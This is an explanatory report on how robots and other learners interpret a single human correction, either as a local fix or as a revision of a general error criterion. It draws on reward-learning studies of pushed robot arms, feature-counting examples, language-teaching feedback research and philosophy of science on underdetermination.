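# What a single correction reveals: local repair versus a general error criterion

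## Two ways to learn from a correction

A robot arm is carrying a cup of coffee to a table, holding it so high that a fall would break it. A person sitting nearby pushes the arm down. The push is a correction, which is an intervention that shows or tells a learner it did something wrong, with or without offering a replacement. The arm can learn from the push in two ways. It can lower the cup this time and leave the rest of its behaviour unchanged, or it can change its general standard for carrying things, so that height above a table counts against any path it plans from then on. Both responses may look the same for the next second or two, and a single push rarely shows which one the person wanted.

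The problem belongs to reward learning, the branch of robotics and machine learning concerned with inferring what people want from what they do and say. Engineers find it hard to fully describe good behaviour in advance. People correct machines anyway, so their corrections take little extra effort to collect and can reveal what the description left out. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) hold in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* that a push should do more than alter the robot's current movement, because it also carries information about the person's general preferences. The same choice between fixing one error and learning a general standard arises for a language model that learns from people's ratings, and for a pupil whose teacher crosses out a word. Robot arms make a good starting point because the path, the push and the standard can all be expressed in equations.

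### What the robot maximises, and what the person is doing

The arm's plan is a trajectory, written $\xi$: the sequence of states it passes through between start and goal. A feature is a measurable property of behaviour, such as the cup's closeness to the table or the shortness of the path. Each feature has a weight, a number saying how much, and in which direction, it counts. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, who worked out the cup example in detail, combine the two in a linear objective, or reward function:

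$$R(\xi;\theta)=\theta\cdot\Phi(\xi)$$

Here $\Phi(\xi)$ is the list of feature totals along the trajectory, $\theta$ is the list of weights, and the dot means multiplying each feature total by its weight and adding the results. The robot plans the trajectory with the highest sum.

A robot arm can carry a cup too high without malfunctioning if it finds the best path under the wrong weights. In an invented example, a straight, high path scores 0.9 for shortness and 0.2 for closeness to the table, while a lower path scores 0.7 and 0.8. If the robot puts a weight of 1 on shortness and 0 on closeness, the high path wins by 0.9 to 0.7. If the weight on closeness is 0.5 instead, the low path wins by 1.1 to 1.0.

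The person has some $\theta$ in mind, and the robot has only an estimate of it. To learn from a push, the robot needs a model of how people's wishes produce pushes. The usual one treats the person as noisily rational (the technical name is Boltzmann-rational): better options are exponentially more likely, but worse ones still happen. If the person chooses an option $c$ from a set $C$, and $\xi_c$ is the trajectory that option leads to, then

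$$P(c\mid\theta)=\frac{\exp(\beta\,R(\xi_c;\theta))}{\sum_{c'\in C}\exp(\beta\,R(\xi_{c'};\theta))}$$

The number $\beta$ measures how reliably the person chooses well. At $\beta=1$, an option worth one unit more than another is about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen; at $\beta=3$, it is about 20 times as likely. At $\beta=0$, every option is equally likely and the choice carries no information. Jeon and colleagues derive the formula from the fairly modest assumption that the person aims for a result within some margin of the best and is otherwise as unpredictable as possible.

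Losey and colleagues add a term for effort. In their version the person's preferred trajectory $\xi_h$, given the robot's current one $\xi_r$, has a probability proportional to

$$\exp\left(R(\xi_h;\theta)-\lambda\lVert\xi_h-\xi_r\rVert^2\right)$$

so that large changes need a large gain in reward to be worth the trouble. This is what makes a push informative. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a robot gives a 10% probability to "this person wants cups kept low" and 90% to "this person doesn't mind". Pushing costs the person two units of effort, and a lower cup is worth four units to someone who wants it. With $\beta=1$ and a choice between pushing and doing nothing, the first kind of person pushes about 88% of the time and the second about 12%. By Bayes' rule, one push lifts the 10% to about 45%. That is a big change, and the robot still can't be sure.

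### Corrections and other kinds of feedback

In this framework, the kinds of feedback differ mainly in what the person could have done instead. Someone who gives a demonstration guides or shows a whole trajectory, and implicitly prefers it to every other trajectory they could have shown. Someone who states a preference chooses between two complete trajectories presented to them. Someone who pushes the robot's arm chooses one displacement at one moment from all those available, and the robot has to fill in the rest of the path.

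Jeon and colleagues illustrate the difference with a small grid on which a robot must get past a rug to a goal. A demonstration rules out objectives that favour crossing the rug, favour dirtying it, or count the goal as bad. A comparison between two paths that both reach the goal rules out only the objectives that favour the rug. A correction gives nearly as much information as the demonstration, but none about the goal, because every path the person could have produced by pushing ends there. A correction always responds to something the learner was already doing, and it gives no information about whatever all the alternatives had in common.

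A bare "no" is the least informative kind of correction. This report counts it as a correction even though it offers no replacement, but Jeon and colleagues use the word only for pushes and class reprimands with reward and punishment. They interpret a punishment as a comparison between what the robot did and what the person expected, because studies of human trainers show that people praise and scold relative to their expectations. The robot may never have observed the expected behaviour. After a push, it has at least one better path to examine, but after a "no" it has to guess both what would have been better and why.

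### Local repair, error criterion and reach

A local repair changes the learner's behaviour only in the situation that the person corrected. An error criterion is the general test the learner uses, in any situation, to judge whether an action is a mistake. For a robot with a linear objective, the weights determine each trajectory's reward, and a trajectory is a mistake to the extent that its reward falls short of the best available trajectory's reward. This shortfall is called regret. Changing one weight can therefore change which paths count as mistakes, even in rooms the robot has never entered.

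The two ways of learning from a correction differ in their reach. *CRAFT* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of simulated robots that learn unstated household rules from yes-or-no verdicts, defines reach exactly. Let $p(a\mid x)$ be the learner's probability that action $a$ is acceptable in situation $x$. The reach of a correction is the set of later pairs $(x,a)$ for which the correction changes $p(a\mid x)$. A pure local repair reaches only the corrected situation, while a revised criterion reaches every situation in which the changed feature can make a difference.

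Zhang and colleagues point out that every learner applies a correction to some range of situations, whether or not a designer considered that range. A system that looks up its most similar past case applies each verdict to whatever resembles the original scene. A system that infers rules applies it to everything the surviving rules cover. In practice, learners fall on a scale between local repair and a general error criterion. Finding where a learner falls on that scale requires changing the situation and observing what it does, not just watching it finish the corrected movement.

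### Three robots and one push

Three arms receive the same downward push. The first uses impedance control, the most common method for arms that work in contact with people. It behaves as though a spring and damper tied it to its planned path, so it gives way under the hand and returns to that path once the person lets go. Losey and colleagues describe this as treating the push as a disturbance. In the model above, the robot treats any given push as equally likely whatever the person wants, so no push can be evidence of what they want.

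The second arm bends its path. Losey and O'Malley (2017), in *Trajectory Deformations from Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, introduced an algorithm that carries the force of the push forward into the planned trajectory:

$$\xi_h=\xi_r+\mu A^{-1}U_h$$

Here $U_h$ is the person's force at the moment of contact and zero at all other moments, and $\mu$ sets the size of the change. The matrix $A$ links each point of the path to its neighbours, so that the path curves smoothly instead of jumping at a single point. The start and the goal stay fixed. The person now affects the arm's future path as well as its current position, and in Losey and O'Malley's experiments people used less effort and produced better movements than with impedance control alone.

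The third arm computes the same bent path but treats it as evidence. It compares the features of $\xi_h$ with those of $\xi_r$ and finds that the person's version lies closer to the table. It then raises the weight on closeness and plans a new path with the updated weights.

| | While the person pushes | After release | At a second table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yields and returns | gives way | resumes the high path | stays high |
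| Bends the path | gives way | follows a path that dips around the push | stays high, unless the bend extends that far |
| Revises the objective | gives way | replans the whole path | goes low there too |

The first two robots are simplified versions of the third. Without the change in weights, the third robot reduces to impedance control. If it also adopts the bent path as its plan, still without changing the weights, it does path bending. Comparisons between the three are fairly clean because most of their components are identical.

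Losey and colleagues compared the bending robot with the learning robot in simulation. A point moving on a plane represented the arm carrying coffee from start to goal. A simulated person who did not want the coffee above a laptop guided the point back whenever it strayed too far from the preferred route. The bending robot accumulated local changes over the seven corrections that the researchers plotted. The learning robot had learned to avoid the laptop after four corrections and then followed the preferred route by itself. It needed fewer corrections and less effort from the person. Both robots bent the path by the same formula, so the difference came from how they used the bent path.

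The learning robot keeps a single best guess at the weights, because tracking the probability of every possible $\theta$ is too slow for an arm that must react while someone is holding it. This simplification seems to worsen performance only slightly. In a simple simulated task where the person wanted the cup nearer the table, the robot ended with a normalised regret of 0.62, compared with 0.55 for a slower method that tracked the probabilities in full.

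The test with real people compared the learning robot with one that used impedance control. The ten participants came from the University of California, Berkeley community. All had technical backgrounds, and none had experience with this robot. The seven-jointed arm began each task with a wrong objective. It did not keep the cup upright in the first task, carried the cup too high in the second, and passed over a laptop in the third. Each participant tried every task twice with each robot, and the order of the robots varied between participants. Because the researchers could not observe participants' private preferences, they chose the right objective themselves, showed participants the original and desired paths, and asked them to correct the arm with as little contact as possible.

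People pushed the learning robot with less total force than the impedance robot (F(1,116) = 86.29) and for less time (F = 75.52). The relevant feature's value on the learning robot's path was also closer to its value on the desired path (F = 21.85). All three differences had p-values below 0.0001. On seven-point scales where higher is better, participants rated the learning robot 5.1 and the impedance robot 1.7 for understanding what they wanted. For working with them, the ratings were 4.8 and 1.8, respectively.

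Participants did not find the learning robot more predictable. Asked how easy it was to anticipate the robot's response, they gave the impedance robot 4.9 and the learning robot 4.7, a difference well within chance. The impedance robot doesn't learn from a push, but it is very easy to anticipate because it always springs back. One participant remarked that after a hard push the learning robot would sometimes "seem to fall into another mode" and then do the task properly. That is a reasonable description of a weight crossing the point at which a different path becomes best. The person feels the force and sees the new path, but can't see the change in weight that connects them.

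These results are weaker evidence on the choice between local repair and a general criterion than the size of the effects suggests. Apart from path length, each task involved one feature, which the robot already had, and participants were teaching a fixed preference, so a general change was always the right response. Under those conditions, revising the objective clearly beats springing back, and the simulation suggests that it also beats bending the path. Neither experiment included a push intended as a narrower correction.

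### Exceptions, slips and rules of grammar

Suppose the person pushed the cup down only because someone was changing a light bulb above the table. The next day the high path is fine again. The bending robot did the right thing, but the learning robot now carries every cup low until somebody pushes it back up. Losey and colleagues allow that people's objectives differ from task to task and from day to day, but their method treats the weights as constant during a task. Zhang and colleagues describe the risks of interpreting a correction too narrowly, so that the robot repeats the mistake in a new scene, or too broadly, so that it gives up acceptable actions.

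Whether the light bulb calls for a local repair or a new criterion depends on what the robot can represent, not just on how rare the situation is. If the robot has a feature for "someone is working overhead", the same push supports a general rule that applies on few days. Without that feature, a repair confined to the one occasion is the closest the robot can get to the right lesson.

A push can also correct a motor slip rather than a bad plan. Suppose the arm planned a low path but a joint jerked upward, and the person pushed it down, as before. The plan already met the person's wishes, so no criterion was at fault. A learner that treats every push as evidence about its objective will needlessly add weight to closeness. Zhang and colleagues guard against this by recording separately whether the movement had its intended effect, whether the chosen action was acceptable and whether the whole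 task succeeded. Each entry can be "unknown". A single record of "failure" would not distinguish a faulty motor from a wrong destination. With separate records, their system draws no conclusion about the household's rules when a movement fails.

People may do something similar. *Mechanisms of Human Motor Learning Do Not Function Independently* describes a model by Therrien and colleagues that divides the variation in a person's movements into exploration, which arises in planning, and motor noise, which arises in execution. They conjecture that after a success, people adjust their choice of action to account for the exploration but not the noise. Patients with degeneration of the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps control movement, behave as though they attribute too much of the variation to noise, and they learn more slowly. So the opposite misjudgement also hinders learning, because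 a learner that dismisses its real errors as slips can't learn from them.

Linguists made this distinction long before roboticists did. In *The Significance of Learner's Errors*, Corder (1967) separated a language learner's systematic errors, which reveal the rules the learner is currently using, from lapses caused by tiredness, strong emotion or a failure of memory. He thought the lapses had no significance for the process of learning, but admitted that the two are difficult to tell apart. *Errors and second language acquisition*, which is written for language tutors, offers a practical test based on whether students can readily find and correct the mistake when they check their work. If they can, it was a slip. By roughly the same test, a robot arm's deviation is a slip if the arm returns to its low path before anyone touches it.

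Even systematic errors don't always have a general rule behind them. Teachers of English as a second language call an error treatable if the student can consult a rule to fix it, as with verb tense, subject–verb agreement and articles, and untreatable if not, as with word choice and idiom. Teachers can respond to either kind with direct feedback, which supplies the right form ("change 'eat' to 'ate'"), or with indirect feedback, which marks the problem or hints at it ("change 'eat' to the past tense"). Direct feedback is enough to repair the sentence, while the hint points the student to a rule that also applies to later sentences.

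Ferris (2006), in *Does error feedback help student writers?*, examined which kind of feedback university teachers gave for each kind of error. The figures below are hers, as reported by Coyne, Galvan-Sosa and colleagues (2025) in *Annotating Errors in English Learners' Written Language Production*.

| Kind of error | Direct feedback | Indirect feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Treatable (a rule exists) | 36.7% | 58.7% |
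| Untreatable (idiosyncratic) | 65.3% | 33.6% |

*Written Corrective Feedback and Its Challenges for Pre-Service ESL Teachers* (Guénette and Lyster, 2013) reports that the teachers had been told to use indirect feedback, which makes the 65.3% more striking. When there was no rule to point to, they mostly supplied the answer anyway.

The form of a correction gives a student or a machine a real but weak cue to how widely it applies. A supplied answer suggests that only this phrase needs to change, while a hint suggests that there is a rule to find. But more than a third of the feedback on treatable errors was direct. Guénette and Lyster found a similar pattern among trainee teachers in Québec, who corrected sentence structure and style directly more often than chance would predict and tended to comment on verbs and articles without giving the answer. Yet the trainees corrected 71% of all errors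 directly, partly for reasons unrelated to the errors. Direct correction took less time, and several trainees were afraid of explaining a rule wrongly.

Experienced teachers don't always agree on whether an error involves a general rule. Coyne and colleagues had two annotators with English teaching experience independently judge whether each of several hundred errors reflected a general rule or a peculiarity of one expression. They agreed on 70% of the first batch. After two rounds of discussing their disagreements and revising the guidelines, they still differed on about one error in five.

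## Why one correction fits many criteria

A robot brings a glass of water to someone working at a table and sets it down beside a laptop, near the table's edge. The person says, "Not there." In this example from Zhang and colleagues, the household wants drinks kept away from the laptop, but nobody has told the robot. The arm moved as planned, so the mistake was in the choice of where to put the glass. The person doesn't explain the objection or say whether other places would be acceptable. Both "keep drinks away from the laptop" and "keep drinks away from the edge" would explain the objection.

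On the next delivery, the laptop is in the middle of the table. The original spot is now far from the laptop but still near the edge, so the laptop rule allows the robot to put the glass there and the edge rule forbids it. The household's wishes haven't changed since yesterday, when both rules forbade the only placement the person had judged.

The general argument has four premises:

1. A correction is a verdict on one action in one situation, sometimes accompanied by a better action.
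2. The rejected action has many properties at once.
3. Several criteria in the learner's hypothesis space, which is the set of all criteria it can represent, count the rejected action as a mistake and any replacement as an improvement.
4. At least two of those criteria give different verdicts in some situation that the learner will meet later.

So the correction alone can't settle how the learner should judge that later situation. Any judgment the learner makes there relies partly on something else, such as a built-in preference for certain rules.

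The conclusion fails if either of the last two premises is false. A robot that represents only distance from the edge has one way to interpret "Not there", so the correction leaves it with a single rule, though the wrong one for this household. If the laptop were bolted to the table's edge, the two rules would hardly ever disagree and the robot could safely pick either.

The problem remains even when the person gives more detailed input. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a person who demonstrates a whole movement that keeps a cup away from a laptop. From that one demonstration, the robot could also conclude that the person wants the cup upright or likes curved paths. A learner that works from raw positions has even more possible explanations than one with a short list of features, and it needs more varied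 examples to choose among them.

### Counting the candidates

Suppose the robot records five yes-or-no properties of each placement, and the rejected one had all five: beside the laptop, near the edge, on the person's left, on bare wood and in the sun. Suppose the robot considers only criteria of the form "anything with all of these properties is wrong", where "these" can be any selection of at least one property. Each property is either in or out, which gives $2^5=32$ selections including the empty one, so there are 31 criteria, and all of them explain the rejection.

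Some of these criteria name a single property and apply to many placements. The one that names all five properties applies only to placements just like the rejected one, so it is close to a local repair. A learner that picks one of these criteria therefore also chooses between a local repair and a general standard.

Now the person accepts a different placement. This rules out every criterion whose properties are all present in the accepted placement, because such a criterion would count that placement as wrong. If the accepted placement shares $k$ of the five properties, accepting it rules out $2^k-1$ criteria.

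| Properties shared with the rejected placement | Criteria ruled out | Criteria left |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 16 |
| 3 | 7 | 24 |
| 2 | 3 | 28 |
| 1 | 1 | 30 |
| 0 | 0 | 31 |

If the robot returns the glass to the original spot after the laptop is gone, and the person accepts it, the two placements share four properties. That leaves 16 criteria, all of which include "beside the laptop". If the robot instead puts the glass on a mat in the middle of the table, away from the laptop but still on the left and in the sun, the placements share two properties. The person's approval rules out only "on the left", "in the sun" and the combination of the two. The laptop, the edge and the bare wood all remain possible reasons for the objection.

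Even the closer contrast leaves 16 candidates, because it shows that the laptop matters but not that it is enough. The criterion could still be "beside the laptop and in the sun." A second rejection with the same cause would leave only the criteria whose properties both placements have. If the person also rejects a glass that is beside the laptop but has none of the other four properties, one criterion remains. For this kind of rule, an accepted placement is most informative when it closely resembles the mistake, and a rejected one when it differs from the earlier mistake as much as possible.

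A correction that includes a replacement ("not there, here") gives the robot both a rejected placement and an accepted one. The robot learns more from the replacement when the person changes less. Sliding the glass along the edge until it is clear of the laptop rules out 15 criteria if nothing else changes, but carrying it to the safest place on the table may rule out hardly any.

### Minimal contrasts and their limits

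Teaching by small differences is an old idea in artificial intelligence. *Generating Contrastive Explanations for Inductive Logic Programming Based on a Near Miss* (Rabold et al., 2021) traces it to Patrick Winston, who in 1970 used the term "near miss" for an example that falls outside a concept but overlaps strongly with examples inside it. If the concept is an arch, a tower of cubes is a far miss, while two pillars with a roof but no gap between the pillars are a near miss, which draws attention to the gap.

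*Formal Models of Active Learning from Contrastive Examples* (Mansouri, Simon and colleagues, 2025) calculates how much such contrasts can reduce the number of questions a learner needs. It studies rules that require every property in some subset of $m$ properties. A learner that can only ask whether particular examples satisfy the rule needs $m$ questions in the worst case. If each answer also comes with the closest example that has the opposite verdict, one question is enough. In the household, the robot would ask about a placement with none of the five properties, which is acceptable. The closest unacceptable placement then has exactly the properties in the rule.

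This advantage disappears when Mansouri and colleagues add one more property, which reverses every verdict when it is present. The closest contrast to any example is now the same example with that property switched. This contrast gives no information about the other properties, so the learner again needs $m$ questions. Mansouri and colleagues present both cases as toy examples and admit that the second rule is somewhat unnatural. Their results also assume that the learner knows how the contrasts are chosen. That is realistic when an engineer designs both the learner and an automatic checker that returns the smallest counterexample, but not when the contrasts come from a person at a table, who follows no published procedure.

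The household example depends on a similar restriction. Five yes-or-no properties can describe 32 placements, and an unrestricted criterion could label each one right or wrong in any combination. One rejection fixes one label and leaves $2^{31}$ criteria, or about 2.1 billion. Each further verdict on a new kind of placement halves the number that remain, however closely the placement resembles the original. The near-identical placement was so informative only because the robot had assumed that the rule was a simple list of properties.

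Physical corrections rarely change only one thing. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, point out that someone who drags a robot arm away from a laptop also moves it relative to the table's edge, lengthens its path and changes its posture. They propose replaying the same robot motion while the person rearranges the scene until the motion becomes acceptable. Because the robot's path and posture stay fixed, neither can explain why the person now accepts the motion.

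The researchers tested the idea in a simulation where a robot arm had to avoid a laptop but not the cup beside it. All four models trained on corrections to the robot learned to avoid the area where the laptop and cup had first stood, rather than the laptop itself. When the training data instead showed the laptop moving away, one model learned a preference close to the right one. It received each object's position relative to the robot's hand as an input. Two models that had to work out such relations for themselves learned to avoid too wide an area, and an older method with little information about the scene never connected the preference with the laptop. A good contrast therefore helps only if the model can represent it. The researchers generated the edits to the scene themselves, so the experiment doesn't show whether ordinary users would choose equally helpful ones. Moving one object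 can also change several relations at once, since a laptop that moves away from the arm may also move away from the cup.

### Half of all directions

Robots that use weights instead of yes-or-no rules face the same ambiguity in a geometric form. Let $\Delta\Phi=\Phi(\xi_h)-\Phi(\xi_r)$ be the change in feature totals from the robot's trajectory to the person's. If the person's trajectory has the higher reward, then

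$$\theta\cdot\Delta\Phi>0$$

and that inequality is everything the correction establishes about the weights. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, show that demonstrations, comparisons, emergency stops and corrections all reduce to inequalities of this type when the person never chooses the worse option. One demonstration yields many such inequalities, and one correction yields only one.

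Doubling every weight doubles every trajectory's reward, so the same trajectory still scores highest and only the direction of $\theta$ matters. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) therefore treats each possible set of weights as a point on a sphere. The inequality cuts the sphere through its centre and rules out half of all directions, however many features the robot has.

In an invented example, the two features are the glass's distance from the laptop and its distance from the edge of the table. The person moves the glass towards the middle, which increases the first distance by 0.3 and the second by 0.4.

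| Weights (laptop, edge) | What such a person wants | $\theta\cdot\Delta\Phi$ |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | drinks away from the laptop | 0.3 |
| (0, 1) | drinks away from the edge | 0.4 |
| (1, −0.5) | drinks away from the laptop, preferably near the edge | 0.1 |
| (−1, 1) | drinks near the laptop, away from the edge | 0.1 |

All four fit the correction. It shows only that the weights on the two distances can't both be negative, so either one could still be positive or negative. If the person had moved the glass along the edge, the change might have been (0.3, 0). Half of all directions would still fit, but the laptop weight would be positive in all of them, while the edge weight could be anything. A minimal contrast leaves as many candidates here as any other correction, but the weight on the feature that changed has the same sign in all of them.

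A learner that keeps only its average estimate can miss how much uncertainty remains. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2026) describes the best case, in which the observed change in features points exactly along the person's true weights. The average of the surviving directions is then correct, but the learner still can't exclude directions almost at right angles to it. If every surviving direction is equally likely, the expected cosine of the angle between a surviving direction and the true one is 0.64 with two features and 0.26 with ten, where 1 would be perfect agreement. *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections* (2018) made a related criticism of the standard method at the time, which kept a single estimate and so proceeded after each correction as if the robot completely understood what the person wanted.

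### Duhem and Goodman

Philosophers of science call this difficulty underdetermination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* distinguishes two versions, and the example of the glass on the table involves both. In the holist version, a prediction fails and the scientist can't tell which of the assumptions behind it was false. In the contrastive version, the same evidence supports several rival theories.

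The holist version goes back to the French physicist Pierre Duhem. In the early nineteenth century, supporters of Newton's optics held that light consists of fast particles, and their theory implied that light travels faster in water than in air. Léon Foucault later found the opposite. In *Physical Theory and Experiment*, Duhem denied that this refuted the particle hypothesis, because the prediction had also depended on assumptions about the forces acting on the particles. The experiment showed that the system contained an error, but "where this error lies is just what it does not tell us". He compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to diagnose from the state of the whole body, rather than to a watchmaker, who can take out each wheel and examine it separately.

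The robot's placement of the glass also assumed that the spot was a hand's breadth from the edge, that the glass was stable, and that the household did not object to drinks beside laptops. "Not there" implies that something was wrong, but the fault may lie in the robot's estimate of the glass's position rather than in its criterion.

Duhem also argued that no single experiment can decide between two theories, and his reasoning applies to the moved laptop. If the robot returns the glass to the original spot and the person says nothing, that silence supports the laptop rule over the edge rule only if the person was looking and would have objected to a bad placement.

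Similar failed predictions can require either a small repair or a new theory, as astronomers found with Uranus and Mercury. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, Adams and Leverrier kept the theory and proposed an unseen planet, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. Mercury also strayed from its predicted orbit, and astronomers proposed another planet, Vulcan, but it did not exist. Einstein's general relativity later explained the discrepancy.

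The best-known example of the contrastive version is Nelson Goodman's, from 1955. An object is "grue" if it is examined before a certain date and is green, or is not examined before then and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but they make different predictions about emeralds first examined after the date. Similarly, a household rule could require drinks to be kept away from the laptop until Friday and next to it from then on. A correction on Tuesday fits that rule and the ordinary rule, that drinks must always be kept away from the laptop, equally well.

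A sensible robot's design would keep it from adopting the Friday rule. Norton (2003), in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New*, observes that Goodman's argument depends on a perfect symmetry between the odd predicates and the ordinary ones. A robot's feature list breaks that symmetry because its designer included a feature for distance from the laptop but none for time until Friday. This rules out the Friday rule before anyone corrects the robot, so the correction plays no part in excluding it.

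### What can narrow the choice

Some philosophers think underdetermination arguments prove much less than they seem to. Laudan, in *Demystifying Underdetermination*, objects that they assume every logically possible hypothesis is reasonable. Norton, in *Must Evidence Underdetermine Theory?* (2003), calls the general thesis speculation that rests on an impoverished account of induction. On this view, the robot should rank its candidates by simplicity and what it already knows about homes.

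That reply is right about the Friday rule and most of the 2.1 billion unrestricted criteria, but it doesn't help with the two rules that matter here, "away from the laptop" and "away from the edge." Each names one property, and ordinary knowledge supports both, since water ruins laptops and glasses fall off tables. A ranking also has to suit the household, and it depends on the designer's choice of features. For example, "beside electronics" is a single property only if the robot has that feature. Otherwise it is a long list of objects.

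General principles of good reasoning can also conflict. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine thought that when people revise their beliefs, they try to keep them simple and to change as few of them as possible. In the counting example, simplicity favours a criterion with one property, which is a general standard. Reluctance to change favours the criterion with all five, because it alters the robot's judgement of the fewest placements and so is nearly a local repair. A robot therefore needs to know how to balance the two principles before it can use either to decide how far to generalise.

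A person's choice of correction can help the robot identify the criterion if the person is trying to teach, knows which explanations the robot is considering, and can produce a contrast that separates them. Someone who wants to teach the robot about laptops will pick a correction that shows what they mean, and the robot can take that into account. But often the person just wants the glass to be safe. The middle of the table is a good choice then because it is far from both hazards, but that also leaves the robot unable to tell which hazard prompted the move.

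People can make mistakes even when they are trying to teach a robot. In one of the robot-arm experiments by Losey and colleagues, two weights were both wrong, and participants accidentally taught one version of the robot the wrong thing and had to undo their corrections. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) note in *Robots That Know What to Ask* that people giving demonstrations may underemphasise a feature because the task is mentally demanding or the movement is physically difficult. A robot that assumes the person chose the clearest possible correction will treat such accidents as intentional.

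One correction may not need to settle the criterion, because more will follow, and under the right conditions they narrow the possibilities quickly. If each new inequality halved the surviving directions, ten corrections would leave about one direction in a thousand. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019) proves that ambiguity falls exponentially when the inequalities are sampled at random. But corrections in a real home are far from random, because they all come from the same few rooms and habits.

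Suppose the laptop always stands at the edge, so that every movement changes the distance from the laptop and the distance from the edge by the same amount $a$. Each correction then gives $a(\theta_1+\theta_2)>0$, which constrains the sum of the two weights but not their difference. Repeating such corrections therefore doesn't help distinguish the laptop rule from the edge rule. Larian and colleagues prove the general result that if the trajectories possible in one environment don't vary in every direction that matters in other environments, even unlimited feedback of every kind fails to rule out some wrong objectives.

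The remedy is to change the environment. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) showed that a learner that can choose its environments can identify a reward over $d$ states, to within an error $\epsilon$, by watching behaviour in a number of environments that grows only as $\log(d/\epsilon)$. Larian and colleagues tested a teaching method that first picks environments that reveal different constraints and then picks the feedback to give in each. In simulated grid worlds, the rewards it taught produced no regret in environments the learner had never seen, while a baseline that drew the same amount of feedback at random from the available environments left substantial regret. The simulated teacher knew the true weights and how every training environment worked, which people in most households would not know.

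A learner's caution can also prevent useful corrections. After "Not there", the robot might decide to avoid both the laptop and the edge. Every later placement is then acceptable, so the person has no reason to speak. The robot gets feedback only on placements it tries, so it never learns that the edge was fine. If it had decided to avoid only the edge, it would eventually have put a glass beside the laptop in the middle of the table, and the person would have objected again. Further corrections can therefore expose a criterion that permits too much, but one that forbids too much can last indefinitely.

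## Which feature was wrong

A person pushes a robot arm down because it is carrying a cup too high. The push lowers the cup, but it also twists the robot's wrist and tilts the cup. The robot has learned only that the person prefers the new path overall, and it has to plan the rest of its path before anyone explains which change mattered. It needs a rule for deciding which weights to change and by how much. This is a form of credit assignment, the problem of deciding what was responsible for an outcome or a piece of feedback. If the robot changes a weight that the person didn't mean to change, the result is unintended learning, which the person may need to undo with further corrections.

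Losey and colleagues compare two rules. All-at-once learning changes the weight of every feature that the push affected. One-at-a-time learning changes only the weight of the feature that the person most probably meant to correct.

### Changing every weight

Under both rules, the robot first spreads the force of the push along its planned path $\xi_r$ to get an intended trajectory $\xi_h$. It then computes $\Delta\Phi$, the change in feature totals from $\xi_r$ to $\xi_h$.

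Next it needs the probability that someone with weights $\theta$ would want $\xi_h$. The noisily rational model gives every trajectory a score, and the robot would have to divide the score of $\xi_h$ by the total over all the trajectories the person might have wanted. An arm can't compute that total while someone is holding it. Losey and colleagues therefore use Laplace's method, which estimates such a total from the function's shape around a single point, here the robot's own path. Since the reward is linear in the features, the result is

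$$P(\xi_h\mid\xi_r,\theta)\approx\exp\left(\theta\cdot\Delta\Phi-\lambda\lVert\xi_h-\xi_r\rVert^2\right)$$

The robot also has a prior, a bell curve of variance $\alpha$ centred on its current estimate $\hat\theta$. Multiplying the two, taking logarithms and dropping every term that doesn't contain $\theta$ leaves

$$\theta\cdot\Delta\Phi-\frac{1}{2\alpha}\lVert\theta-\hat\theta\rVert^2$$

The first part keeps growing as the weights move in the direction of $\Delta\Phi$, and the second part holds them near their old values. The slope is $\Delta\Phi-(\theta-\hat\theta)/\alpha$, and setting it to zero gives the all-at-once update:

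$$\theta\leftarrow\hat\theta+\alpha\,\Delta\Phi$$

Engineers usually call $\alpha$ the learning rate, but in this derivation it also measures how unsure the robot is about its current weights. Each weight moves in proportion to the change in its feature, so an accidental change shifts the weight as much as a deliberate one of the same size.

The all-at-once update with $\alpha=1$ appeared earlier in work on search engines and film recommendations. *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2012) studies systems whose users respond to a result with a somewhat better one. For example, someone who is recommended film A and rents film B has shown a preference for B, though they might have liked a third film even more. The paper's algorithm, the Preference Perceptron, adds the features of the user's choice to the weights and subtracts the features of the system's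 choice. *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* (Jain, Sharma and colleagues, 2016) applies the idea to two robots, PR2 and Baxter, whose users slightly improved a proposed trajectory. Those robots used each improvement the next time they did the task, whereas the arm that Losey and colleagues used replans during the task.

Coactive learning comes with a guarantee. Suppose each correction closes at least a fraction $\kappa$ of the gap in reward between the system's result and the best available one. Then the average regret over $T$ rounds is at most

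$$\frac{2B\lVert\theta^*\rVert}{\kappa\sqrt{T}}$$

where $\theta^*$ is the vector of true weights and $B$ is an upper limit on the length of the feature vector. Four times as many corrections halve this bound, and Shivaswamy and Joachims prove that no algorithm can improve on the $1/\sqrt{T}$ rate in general. People do seem to supply real improvements most of the time. In a web-search study with 16 students, putting the results they had clicked at the top made the ranking better for about 60% of queries and worse for about 10%.

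An accidental side effect doesn't break the guarantee as long as the correction still raises the total reward enough. But the guarantee only covers average performance over many rounds, in the situations that came up. The weights can still be wrong, and we can conclude little from the guarantee about an arm that somebody hopes to correct with two or three pushes.

### Changing one weight

One-at-a-time learning assumes that the person wants to change a single feature at any given moment, though they may turn to a different one a moment later. The robot first works out what a perfect correction of each feature would look like. Its path is the best one for its current weights, so a slightly different weight on feature $i$ would give a slightly different best path. The resulting changes in the feature totals form a vector:

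$$J_i=\frac{\partial\Phi(\xi_r)}{\partial\hat\theta_i}$$

A perfect corrector who wanted only weight $i$ to change would push so that $\Delta\Phi$ pointed along $J_i$. Real people miss, so Losey and colleagues treat pushes as more probable the better they line up with that direction:

$$P(\Delta\Phi\mid i)\propto\exp\left(|J_i\cdot\Delta\Phi|\right)$$

The bars make the value positive, because the person may want the weight raised or lowered. The robot picks the feature $i^*$ with the highest probability.

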